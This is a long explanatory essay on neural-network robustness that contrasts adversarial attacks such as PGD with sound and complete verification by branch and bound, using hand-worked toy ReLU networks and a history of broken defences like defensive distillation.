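# Why adversarial attacks cannot certify a neural network's robustness and complete verification can

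## What a robustness claim says, and what an attack and a proof each show

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as scanned digits into 0 to 9. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. In the early 2010s, researchers found that a change to an image too small for a person to notice can change the answer of an otherwise accurate network. They named such altered inputs adversarial examples. A network is robust around an input if no allowed change to that input alters its answer.

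An adversarial attack searches for a change to the input that makes the network fail, while a verifier tries to prove that no such change exists. Attacks are much faster. *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2021) reports that the classical exact method of verification takes hours even for a small network. But a failed attack doesn't show that a network is robust, because a robustness claim says that no harmful change exists, and the search may have missed one.

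### The claim

The input to a network is a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The output is one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes how the network alternates two operations between input and output. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, sums them and adds a constant. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces a negative result with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Without the ReLUs, the whole network would be a single linear function, and we could find its lowest value over a range of inputs by setting each input to whichever end of its range lowers the result. This method no longer works when the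 network has ReLUs.

Next we need to specify the perturbation set, which is the set of inputs an attacker may choose from. The usual choice lets each input number move up or down by at most ε, independently of the others. This set is a box centered on the original input x₀, and is called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. A common ε for CIFAR-10 is 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or 8/255 when pixels run from 0 to 1.

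The last ingredient is the margin:

h(x) = (score of the correct class at x) − (highest score of any other class at x)

If the picture shows a ship and the scores are 4.1 for ship, 3.2 for lorry and −1.0 for cat, the margin is 0.9. The answer is correct when the margin is positive, and a tie counts as a failure. The robustness claim, in the form that Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, use, is then:

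for every x in the perturbation set, h(x) > 0.

Its negation is:

for some x in the perturbation set, h(x) ≤ 0.

Such an x is a counterexample. Both statements depend on one number, the smallest margin anywhere in the set, which we call m\*. The claim is true if m\* is positive and false otherwise. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that computing m\* exactly is NP-hard, and every known exact method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Attacks and verifiers can bound m\* without always taking that long, attacks from above and verifiers from below.

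### What an attack computes

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran it on the loss function used in training. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, ran it on the margin directly, which is easier to follow. It goes like this:

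1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at that point. For each input number, the gradient gives the direction in which a small move would lower the margin.
3. Move every input number by a small fixed step α in its margin-lowering direction.
4. Project: if a number has moved further than ε from its original value, put it back at exactly ε. (For images, also keep it within the legal pixel range.)
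5. If the margin is now zero or negative, stop and report a counterexample. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the budget of steps runs out.

One round is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign ∇h(xₜ)), where Π is the projection. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale and 40 steps of size α = 0.01, enough to travel from the centre of the box to its edge. A user with more time restarts the attack from other random points.

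Suppose the lowest margin that PGD reaches is 0.4. Since that point lies in the perturbation set, m\* can't be higher than 0.4. But PGD gives only an upper bound on the smallest margin, so m\* could be 0.39 or −3. The gradient describes the slope only at the current point, and the margin of a ReLU network has many local minima. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about gradient descent in general, which can settle at a low point but can't guarantee that no lower one exists.

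Attacks do miss counterexamples in practice. Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their MNIST networks with 40 steps from one starting point and measured 93.2% accuracy. When they attacked the same network with 100 steps and 20 starting points, accuracy fell to 89.3%, so the first attack had missed counterexamples for at least 3.9% of the images. In another experiment, they restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They reasonably took this as evidence that no gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that the experiments did not rule out isolated points with much higher loss. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the harm that exists and the harm that a given attack finds the network's "obscurity" to that attack. Nobody can measure this gap from the attack's results alone.

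An attack can refute a robustness claim but cannot prove it. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on the same limit in ordinary software: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". One counterexample refutes the claim, and anyone can check it by running the network once on that input. If an attack tries a million inputs and finds no counterexample, the claim remains open, because it covers every point in the box and the attack has checked only a million of them.

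Tests can prove the claim in one case, when we also know a limit L on how fast any class score can change per unit of change in the input. The margin is a difference of two scores, so within the box it can fall by at most 2Lε, and a margin larger than that at the centre proves the claim after a single run of the network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial built on this inequality. With a margin of 0.9, L = 10 and ε = 8/255, the margin can fall by at most about 0.63, so the claim is proved. With L = 1,000 the limit on the fall is about 63, and the test proves nothing. Multiplying the limits of the separate layers is an easy way to estimate L, but for a network trained in the ordinary way the result is usually far too large. When the proof does work, it relies on L, which holds at every point in the box and which tests alone cannot establish.

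### What a verifier computes

A verifier computes a lower bound on m\*, a number guaranteed to be no higher than the margin at any point of the set. If this bound is positive, the claim is true.

The simplest way to get a lower bound on the correct class's lead over the other classes is interval bound propagation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the method and its use in training. It starts with a range for each input instead of a single number, and computes the range of possible values at each layer in turn. It then subtracts the highest possible score of any other class from the lowest possible score of the correct class. No input within the starting ranges can produce a smaller lead. The smallest lead that any real input produces may be much larger, though, because the method doesn't account for many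 quantities in the network depending on the same inputs. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere between −1 and 1. These errors accumulate over many layers.

Suppose the interval method gives a lower bound of −2.1 for our picture, and the lowest value PGD finds is 0.4. Then m\* is somewhere between −2.1 and 0.4, so we don't know its sign. A better attack might bring the upper bound below zero, or a tighter method might raise the lower bound above zero. We can also divide the problem into smaller parts and bound each part separately until every one is settled. Most complete verifiers use this method, which is called branch and bound.

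A verifier is usually called *sound* if it never returns "proved" when a counterexample exists. Even a program that always returns "unknown" is sound by this definition. A verifier is *complete* if it is sound and, given enough time, always returns either "proved" or "counterexample found". An *incomplete* verifier is also sound, but on some problems it returns "unknown" however long it runs. Some papers use these terms differently. Liu and colleagues treat termination as a separate property, and Bunel and colleagues class attacks as "unsound" methods because an attack can only disprove some false claims.

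| Answer | From an attack | From an incomplete verifier | From a complete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample found | The claim is false | The claim is false (some of these tools run an attack as well) | The claim is false |
| Proved | Never occurs | The claim is true | The claim is true |
| Neither | "None found": the claim is open | "Unknown": open, and more time may not help | Timeout: open, though enough time would settle it |

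The last cell matters in practice because "enough time" can be longer than anyone can wait. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of the field's annual competition, where every problem has a time limit. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns ten points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must supply the input, and the organisers run the network on it to check. They have no equally quick test for the answer "proved", so accepting that answer means trusting the verifier's code and the rounding in its arithmetic.

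### Accuracy figures as bounds

The same reasoning extends from one input to the test-set percentages that papers usually report. The true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly at every point of the perturbation set. Attack accuracy, the share on which an attack fails, is an upper bound on it, because every attack fails on a robust input. Verified accuracy, the share that a sound verifier proves robust, is a lower bound. The gap between the two bounds consists of inputs that the attack failed to break and the verifier failed to prove robust.

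The gap between a network's accuracy under attack and its verified accuracy depends heavily on how it was trained. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to be easier to verify. At ε = 8/255, it kept 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong suite of attacks, and a complete verifier with a time limit proved 35.84%, so we know its true robust accuracy to within a percentage point. They trained this network with the help of a "teacher" network, which had been trained on adversarial examples without regard to verification. The teacher kept 41.99% accuracy under the same attacks, but its verified accuracy was about zero. The verifier failed on each of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each, and the researchers stopped testing after those ten.

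The teacher's attack accuracy is five points higher than the student's, but the student's verified accuracy is nearly 36 points higher than the teacher's. The teacher may well be more robust, since a network is unlikely to withstand AutoAttack by luck. But we only know that its true robust accuracy is between roughly 0% and 41.99%, and most of that range is below the student's verified accuracy. Language models can have a similar gap between attack and verified accuracy. For some small text classifiers under synonym substitution, *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports that true robust accuracy is between 0% and about 50%.

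*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) accordingly advises researchers to design attacks around the particular defence "to give an upper bound of robustness". Assurance requires a lower bound.

### Are there really infinitely many inputs?

Each colour value in an ordinary 8-bit image is a whole number from 0 to 255, so the box around a picture contains a finite number of images, and a computer could in principle test them all.

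In principle, one could test every allowed variant of an image. At ε = 8/255, each value can move up or down by up to 8 steps, which gives 17 options (fewer for values close to 0 or 255). With 3,072 values, there are up to 17^3072 variants, or about 10^3780. A machine that had tested a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36. Shrinking ε to a single step, 1/255, still leaves up to 3^3072 variants, or about 10^1466. The count grows exponentially with the number of input values, so a smaller ε or a faster computer won't make exhaustive testing practical.

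Verifiers treat the box as continuous because they can analyze whole regions of it at once. A proof for the continuous box covers every 8-bit image inside it. The continuous claim is slightly stronger than the one about stored images, because a verifier may return a counterexample with fractional pixel values that an ordinary image file can't store, and the network may classify the rounded image correctly.

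### What a perfect proof leaves out

Assume now that the proof is flawless. It still concerns one network, one input, one label and one perturbation set.

Brau and colleagues define a certificate as a guarantee that the network's answer stays the same, and they note that a network which is "confidently wrong" at some input can be certified as giving the same wrong answer all around it. Using the margin of the correct class avoids this, provided that the label, which a person assigns, is right and stays right throughout the box. That assumption is safe for small ε but fails for large ε. Mądry and colleagues observe that if pixels on a 0-to-1 scale can move by more than 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey.

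A proof for one photograph also guarantees nothing about other photographs, including those the network will classify in use, or about a retrained copy of the network. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks with the same recipe and different random seeds. Their ordinary accuracies were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, a verifier proved robustness on an average of 54.3 of 100 images per network, with a standard deviation of 28.9. Part of that spread may reflect how hard each network is to verify within the five-minute limit rather than how robust it is. Even so, anyone who retrains a network has to verify it again. On a second data set, images of the surface of Mars, the number of images verified for a network in one set of fifty sometimes poorly predicted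 the number in another fifty, with a correlation as low as 0.31.

The proof doesn't cover changes larger than ε, and accuracy can drop steeply beyond that point. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network for changes up to 0.3, and its accuracy under PGD falls sharply soon after that value. The attack's evidence is conclusive here because it found actual counterexamples.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that sets built from pixel-by-pixel changes do not capture variations such as the weather in a scene or the features of a face. They also miss simpler changes. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes some colour values along every sharp edge by far more than 8 steps out of 255. The shifted picture is outside the box, so the proof doesn't apply to it, though most people couldn't tell the two pictures apart.

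## Two small networks an attack cannot tell apart, solved by hand

A network with one input and three ReLUs is small enough to attack and verify on paper. Its output is the margin itself:

h(x) = 0.5 − c · [ReLU(x − 0.6) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.7) + ReLU(x − 0.8)]

The original input is x₀ = 0 and ε is 1, so the perturbation set contains every x from −1 to 1. We can choose the weight c. We will compare two networks that differ only in this weight, one with c = 4 and one with c = 6.

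The three ReLUs switch on at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so we can call them the left, middle and right neurons. Between those points the margin is a straight line:

| Range of x | Left | Middle | Right | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.6 | off | off | off | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | on | off | off | 0.5 − c(x − 0.6) |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | on | on | off | 0.5 − c(0.8 − x) |
| 0.8 to 1 | on | on | on | 0.5 |

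The margin is 0.5 except between x = 0.6 and x = 0.8, where it dips in a V shape to a minimum of 0.5 − 0.1c at x = 0.7. This minimum is 0.1 when c = 4, so that network is robust, but −0.1 when c = 6, so that network is not.

### What the attack reports

PGD starts at x = 0, where the slope is zero and so gives no direction that lowers the margin. The attack stays at 0 until it runs out of steps, then reports no counterexample and a lowest margin of 0.5. The report and every number the attack computed are the same for both networks, so nobody could tell from these results which network is robust.

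The flat stretch keeps the example simple, but the attack would fail without it too. If we add 0.01x to h, the flat parts get a slope of 0.01. PGD then moves left from 0, away from the dent, and ends at x = −1 with a margin of 0.49 for both networks.

Testing evenly spaced points does not distinguish the networks either. At eleven points spaced 0.2 apart from −1 to 1, both have a margin of exactly 0.5. The tests can prove more when combined with a limit on the slope, because no x is more than 0.1 away from a tested point. The table shows that the first network's slope is never steeper than 4, so its margin can't fall below 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 between tests, which proves the claim. The second network's limit is 6, so its margin can't fall below −0.1, which neither proves nor disproves the claim. A cruder limit, such as the sum of the sizes of the weights (4 + 8 + 4 = 16 for c = 4), would be too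 loose to prove the claim even for the first network.

### Would more restarts help?

With one input, random restarts would usually find a counterexample to the second network. The dent, between 0.6 and 0.8, covers a tenth of the interval, so a random start has a one in ten chance of landing in it. From there, PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches a counterexample within nine steps. With twenty random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88%.

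The odds are much worse with more inputs. Take ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a network with a single ReLU:

h(x₁, …, x₁₀) = 0.5 − c · ReLU(x₁ + … + x₁₀ − 9)

The ReLU is on only where the inputs add up to more than 9. Its highest output is 10 − 9 = 1, at the corner where every input equals 1. The lowest margin is therefore 0.5 − c, which is 0.1 for c = 0.4 and −0.1 for c = 0.6. Wherever the ReLU is off, the margin is 0.5 and the gradient is zero.

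The gradient is non-zero in 1/3,715,891,200 of the box. To see this, let yᵢ = 1 − xᵢ be the distance of each input from 1. The ReLU is on where y₁ + … + y₁₀ < 1, and no yᵢ is negative. This region is a corner of the box with volume 1/10! = 1/3,628,800. The box has sides of length 2, so its volume is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the region fills 1/(3,628,800 × 1,024) of it.

An attack that starts at a random point outside that piece never moves. Even 100,000 random starts, as many as Mądry and colleagues used for each image, would have only about a 1 in 37,000 chance of finding the counterexample. A 50% chance would require about 2.6 billion starts.

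An attacker could object that the box has only 1,024 corners, and that testing all of them finds the counterexample at once. This is true, but the dent doesn't have to be in a corner. Consider

h(x) = 0.5 − 2c · ReLU(0.5 − |x₁ − p₁| − … − |x₁₀ − p₁₀|).

This is also a ReLU network, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). Its dent is centred on the point p, and we can choose any p whose coordinates are between −0.5 and 0.5. The dent has the same depth and volume as before. For any list of three million starting points, we can choose p so that all of them miss the dent.

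Trained networks rarely have such large flat regions, so these examples aren't evidence of how often attacks fail in practice. But they show that no fixed number of failed restarts can prove a network robust.

### A lower bound from straight lines

A verifier needs a number that the margin can't go below. The bends in the ReLUs make the exact minimum hard to compute, so the verifier replaces each bend with linear constraints that the ReLU always satisfies. Suppose the input z of a ReLU can be anything from l to u, where l is negative and u is positive. The neuron is then unstable, and its output r satisfies

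r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third constraint is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from output 0 at z = l to output u at z = u. The graph never rises above this line. The three constraints enclose a triangle, so the method is called the triangle relaxation. Ehlers (2017) used it to approximate a whole network at once in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*.

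A relaxation permits every pair (z, r) in the triangle, including pairs that no ReLU could produce. The lowest margin over this larger set may be below the true minimum but not above it, so it is a safe lower bound. Finding it means solving a linear program, which is the problem of minimising a linear function subject to linear constraints. Standard software solves these exactly, apart from rounding.

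For the one-input network with c = 4, let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the outputs of the left, middle and right neurons. The margin is

h = 0.5 − 4r₁ + 8r₂ − 4r₃,

so it is lowest when r₁ and r₃ are as large as possible and r₂ is as small as possible. The constraints limit them as follows:

- The left neuron's input, x − 0.6, is between −1.6 and 0.4, so r₁ ≤ 0.2(x + 1).
- The right neuron's input, x − 0.8, is between −1.8 and 0.2, so r₃ ≤ 0.1(x + 1).
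- The middle neuron's output r₂ is at least 0 and at least x − 0.7.

Up to x = 0.7 we can set r₂ to 0. The relaxed margin is then 0.5 − 1.2(x + 1), which falls as x increases. Beyond 0.7, r₂ has to increase with x, and this raises the relaxed margin faster than the other two terms lower it. The minimum is therefore at x = 0.7:

0.5 − 1.2 × 1.7 = −1.54.

The true margin at 0.7 is 0.1, so the bound of −1.54 is valid but too loose to be useful. It is so low because the relaxation allows the left neuron to output 0.34 at this point, when its actual output is 0.1, and the right neuron to output 0.17, when its actual output is 0. Interval arithmetic gives an even looser bound of −1.9.

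### One split settles both networks

The verifier now splits the problem into two cases, one where the middle neuron is off (x ≤ 0.7) and one where it is on (x ≥ 0.7). Every x from −1 to 1 falls in at least one of them.

**In the half with x ≤ 0.7**, the middle neuron outputs 0. The right neuron's input is now at most −0.1, so it also outputs 0. Only the left neuron is still unstable, with an input between −1.6 and 0.1, so r₁ ≤ (x + 1)/17. This bound is at most 0.1, so the margin is at least 0.5 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.1.

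In the half with x ≥ 0.7, the middle neuron outputs x − 0.7. The left neuron's input is at least 0.1, so it is always on and outputs x − 0.6. Only the right neuron is unstable. Its input lies between −0.1 and 0.2, so its output r₃ is at most (2/3)(x − 0.7). Putting these into the formula gives a margin of at least 0.1 + (4/3)(x − 0.7). This bound has a minimum of 0.1, at x = 0.7.

Both halves have a positive lower bound, so the margin is positive on the whole interval and the c = 4 network is robust. Here are the bounds for both networks:

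| Region | Left | Middle | Right | Lower bound, c = 4 | Lower bound, c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 | unstable | unstable | unstable | −1.54 | −2.56 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 0.7 | unstable | off | off | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.7 ≤ x ≤ 1 | on | on | unstable | 0.1 | −0.1 |

For c = 6, both halves have a lower bound of −0.1, at x = 0.7. A negative bound alone doesn't refute the claim, since the first bound for the robust network was negative too. The verifier has to run the real network at x = 0.7, where the margin is also −0.1, which makes this point a counterexample. A verifier that runs the network at the lowest point of each relaxation finds it before splitting, because the first relaxation is also lowest at x = 0.7.

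With c = 5, the lowest margin is exactly 0, and the only counterexample in the interval is x = 0.7, where the scores tie. A starting point drawn uniformly at random has zero probability of being 0.7. The linear program still finds the counterexample, for the same reason as before.

The bound improves after the split only if the verifier recomputes the ranges of the neurons' inputs. If it kept the old ranges for the left and right neurons, the bound would stay at −1.54 in both halves. Bunel and colleagues recommend updating these ranges after each split, but note that updating all of them can take a lot of computation in a large network and that updating only some layers is sometimes enough.

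Three ReLUs have 2³ = 8 activation patterns, but only the four in the first table occur. The middle neuron can't be on while the left one is off, for example, because x would have to be both above 0.7 and below 0.6. The proof needed only two regions because it still worked with one unstable neuron in each.

The ten-input networks are even easier. The single ReLU's input is between −19 and 1, so its output is at most 1, and the margin is at least 0.5 − c. For c = 0.4 this bound is 0.1, which proves the claim without any split. For c = 0.6 the bound is −0.1, reached at the corner where all inputs equal 1, and running the network there confirms the counterexample. Moving the dent to another point p doesn't change the bound. The verifier doesn't have to find the dent by chance, because it works from the weights, which contain the dent's position.

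### The algorithm

Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published branch and bound in 1960 for optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Bunel and colleagues showed that several existing verifiers were special cases of branch and bound. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), most modern verifiers combine splitting with bounds in this way.

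The version below follows the outline that De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, give, with the linear program written out:

```
open = [the whole perturbation set]

while open is not empty:
    if the time limit has passed:
        return "timeout"
    take a region R from open
    compute the range of every ReLU input on R
    solve the linear program for the relaxed margin on R
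    if its constraints contradict each other:
        continue                  # R contains no inputs
    L = the minimum, x = the input where it occurs
    if L > 0:
        continue                  # R is proved
    if the network's real margin at x is 0 or less:
        return "counterexample found", x
    choose a ReLU that is still unstable on R
    add to open: the part of R where this ReLU is off
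    add to open: the part of R where this ReLU is on

return "proved"
```

The verifier can also look for counterexamples in other ways. Bunel and colleagues point out that a heuristic is good enough for this part. De Palma and colleagues search each unresolved sub-problem for a counterexample, using adversarial attacks to speed up the search. An attack is thus useful in a complete verifier, which stops as soon as the attack succeeds and otherwise continues with its bounds.

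A classifier with ten classes has nine rivals to the correct class. The simplest approach is to run the search once for each rival, with the difference between the two scores as the margin. The network is robust if all nine searches return "proved".

Which ReLU the verifier splits first affects the running time but not the answer. In the c = 4 network, splitting the left neuron first closes the part with x ≤ 0.6 immediately, since all three neurons are off there. The other part has a lower bound of −0.1, so it needs another split, and the proof has three regions instead of two. Splitting the right neuron first also gives three regions.

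In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) give a similar example with two neurons, whose inputs are 2x₁ and x₁ − x₂, where x₂ is never negative. If the first neuron is off, x₁ is at most 0, so the second must be off too, and this branch needs no further splitting on these neurons. They trained a program to choose the splits for a verifier of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and average verification time fell by between 5.88% and 56.20% compared with existing rules.

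Some verifiers split the ranges of the inputs instead of the ReLUs, which works best when there are few inputs.

### Why the search must end

This paragraph assumes no time limit and exact arithmetic. Each split fixes one more ReLU as on or off within a region, and the verifier never splits a ReLU that is already fixed there. With N ReLUs, each region therefore results from at most N splits, so the search produces at most 2^N final regions, which is the number of activation patterns. Counting intermediate regions, the verifier examines at most 2^(N+1) − 1 regions. For N = 3 the limit is 15, and the proof above needed three regions.

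We also have to show that the verifier can settle a region with no unstable ReLUs left. Throughout such a region, each ReLU in the first layer either always passes on its input or always outputs zero, so its output is a linear function of the network's input (plus a constant). The second layer computes weighted sums of these outputs, so the inputs to its ReLUs are linear functions too. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the class scores and the margin.

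The conditions that define the region are also linear, because "this ReLU is on" now means that some linear function of the input is at least zero. Together with the limits of the box, they enclose a polytope, a shape with flat sides. In one dimension it is an interval, such as 0.7 to 0.8. The verifier has to minimise a linear function over this polytope, which is a linear program with no relaxation. Ehlers uses the same reduction for networks in which every neuron's state is fixed.

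The linear program has three possible outcomes. If the constraints contradict each other, the region contains no inputs. If the minimum is positive, the claim is true throughout the region. If the minimum is zero or negative, the real network has that same margin at the point where the minimum occurs, so that point is a counterexample. Each outcome settles a region with nothing left to split, so the search always ends with an answer.

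The argument depends on the network having a finite number of linear pieces, so it also works for max-pooling, an operation common in image networks that returns the largest of several values. It does not work if smooth functions such as sigmoid or tanh replace the ReLUs, because fixing a finite number of on/off states doesn't make these functions linear.

Termination is a weak guarantee in practice, because 2^N is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ even for a modest network with 300 ReLUs. The search is practical only when the bounds close most regions long before all the ReLUs are fixed.

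### What the proof relies on

The answer "proved" relies on two things. The first is that the final regions cover the whole perturbation set. Each split preserves coverage, because the input to a ReLU is always at most zero or at least zero. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, states this lemma: a region contains a counterexample exactly when at least one of its parts does. Applying the lemma from the final regions back up to the original box gives a proof for the box. Gokavarapu requires the parts not to overlap, while the two halves above share the point x = 0.7. This doesn't affect the proof, because the verifier just checks that point twice. A gap between the parts, however, could contain a counterexample that the verifier would miss.

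The second requirement is that every lower bound is valid. In the ten-input network with c = 0.6, suppose a bug makes the verifier compute the ReLU's highest possible output as 0.8 instead of 1. The lower bound becomes 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.02, and the verifier returns "proved" for a network that has a counterexample.

Both requirements can be checked after the search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes proofs as trees, with a split at each branching point and a short certificate for each final region. A separate program confirms that the splits are correct and that each certificate rules out a counterexample. *PICID* (2025) has an example shaped like ours, in which one split leads to two closed regions.

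A certificate lists the number to multiply each constraint by before adding them up. For the half with x ≤ 0.7 in the c = 4 network, the numbers are 4 and 4/17. Multiplying r₁ ≤ (x + 1)/17 by 4 gives 4r₁ ≤ (4/17)(x + 1), and multiplying x ≤ 0.7 by 4/17 gives (4/17)x ≤ (4/17) × 0.7. Adding the two inequalities gives 4r₁ ≤ 0.4, so the margin 0.5 − 4r₁ is at least 0.1, and no counterexample can exist in this half. For the other half, the numbers are 4 and 4/3. Anyone can check this arithmetic without knowing how the verifier found the numbers, but they also need a justification for the ranges used to derive the constraints, such as the upper bound of 0.1 on the left neuron's input when x ≤ 0.7.

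Completeness has a further requirement, which is that the verifier solves the last sub-problems exactly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, proved that a search can fail here even though all its bounds are valid. They studied fast methods that set each split ReLU to on or off but then drop the condition that came with the split. In the c = 4 network, such a method can reach a region in which the left neuron is off and the middle one is on. This region is empty, because no x is both at most 0.6 and at least 0.7. The fast method instead computes a minimum over the whole interval from −1 to 1. With the right neuron off, it gets

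0.5 + 8 × (−1 − 0.7) = −13.1,

at x = −1. The real margin at that point is 0.5, so it isn't a counterexample. No ReLUs are left to split either, and the search is stuck. The verifier is still sound, since it hasn't returned a wrong answer, but it isn't complete. Xu and colleagues repaired this by running a linear program when the fast method gets stuck, which detects that the region is empty.

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the conditions within a fast method by adding each one to the margin, multiplied by a number β that is zero or positive. In the empty region above, the conditions are x − 0.6 ≤ 0 and 0.7 − x ≤ 0. Any input in the region would satisfy both, so adding β(x − 0.6) + β(0.7 − x) could not raise the margin there, and the result would still be a valid lower bound. But the added terms sum to 0.1β for every x, so we can make the lower bound as high as we like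 by increasing β, which is possible only if the region is empty.

### If the search stops early

A search that runs out of time has still proved the claim for every region it has closed. The lowest bound among all the current regions, open and closed, is a valid lower bound for the whole perturbation set. Wang and colleagues use this to turn their complete verifier into an incomplete one with a short time limit. If the lowest bound is still zero or negative when time runs out, the robustness claim remains undecided, and the time-limited version by De Palma and colleagues returns "inconclusive".

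The share of the box that the verifier has closed is a poor guide to whether the claim is true. Suppose a verifier splits the left neuron first and stops after closing the part with x ≤ 0.6. It has proved the claim for 80% of the interval, where the margin is exactly 0.5. This partial proof holds for both c = 4 and c = 6, and the dent is in the remaining 20%.

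## Published defences that withstood their authors' attacks and later failed

The small networks above were built so that attacks would miss their counterexamples. Attacks have also missed counterexamples in trained image classifiers, though usually nobody intended this. From 2015 onwards, researchers published many defences, which are changes to a network or its training meant to make it robust. Their evidence was usually that known attacks failed. Other researchers then improved the attacks and found counterexamples.

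### Defensive distillation

A classifier usually converts its scores into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Dividing the scores by a temperature T above 1 first makes the probabilities more even. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network at a high temperature and used its probabilities as labels for training a second network at the same temperature. They then ran the second network with T set back to 1. An attack that succeeded 95.89% of the time against an ordinary MNIST network succeeded 0.45% of the time against the distilled one. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which the researchers took as a sign that the network was less sensitive to changes in its input.

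Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the defence's apparent robustness to the size of the network's scores. Training at T = 100 divides the scores by 100, so the network learns to produce scores about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when T is set back to 1. The absolute values of a network's ten scores added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and to 482 with it.

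The ship picture from earlier has scores of 4.1 for ship, 3.2 for lorry and −1.0 for cat, so softmax gives the ship a probability of 71%. The gradient of the usual training loss shrinks as this probability approaches 100%. If we multiply all the scores by 100, the probability falls short of 100% by only about 10⁻³⁷ percentage points, and the computed gradient is practically zero. The margin at every input is also multiplied by 100, which leaves its sign unchanged. The network therefore has exactly the same counterexamples as before, but the attack has almost no gradient to follow towards them.

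The attack that Papernot and colleagues had defeated could also run on the raw scores instead of the probabilities. There it chose pixels poorly, because the scores were large and its selection rule gave as much weight to classes the network had no chance of choosing as to the leading ones. Carlini and Wagner corrected for the scale, made two other small changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of images against a distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels. They admit that this comparison isn't entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it gives no evidence that distillation helped.

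In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that distillation also stopped a second known attack, the fast gradient sign method. That attack also takes its direction from the gradient of the loss, so its failure was weak evidence of robustness. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

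### Nine defences from one conference

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Nine of the accepted defences claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network but offered no proof. Seven of these nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design left gradient-based attacks without a useful direction. Obfuscated gradients are a form of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients don't lead towards its counterexamples.

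Four of the seven show the main causes:

| Defence | Accuracy claimed | After re-evaluation | Why the first attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: turns each colour value into a string of zeros and ones | 50% | 0% | The encoding changes in jumps, and the authors' substitute for a gradient was weak |
| Input transformations: crop, compress or rebuild the image | over 60% | 0% | Some of the transformations have no usable gradient, and some are random |
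| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | The attack fitted a few fixed random patterns and not the whole range |
| PixelDefend: cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% | The authors thought an attack through the cleaning step impractical |

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the random-resizing defence, dismissed a stronger attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues later ran an attack of that kind by averaging gradients over random draws.

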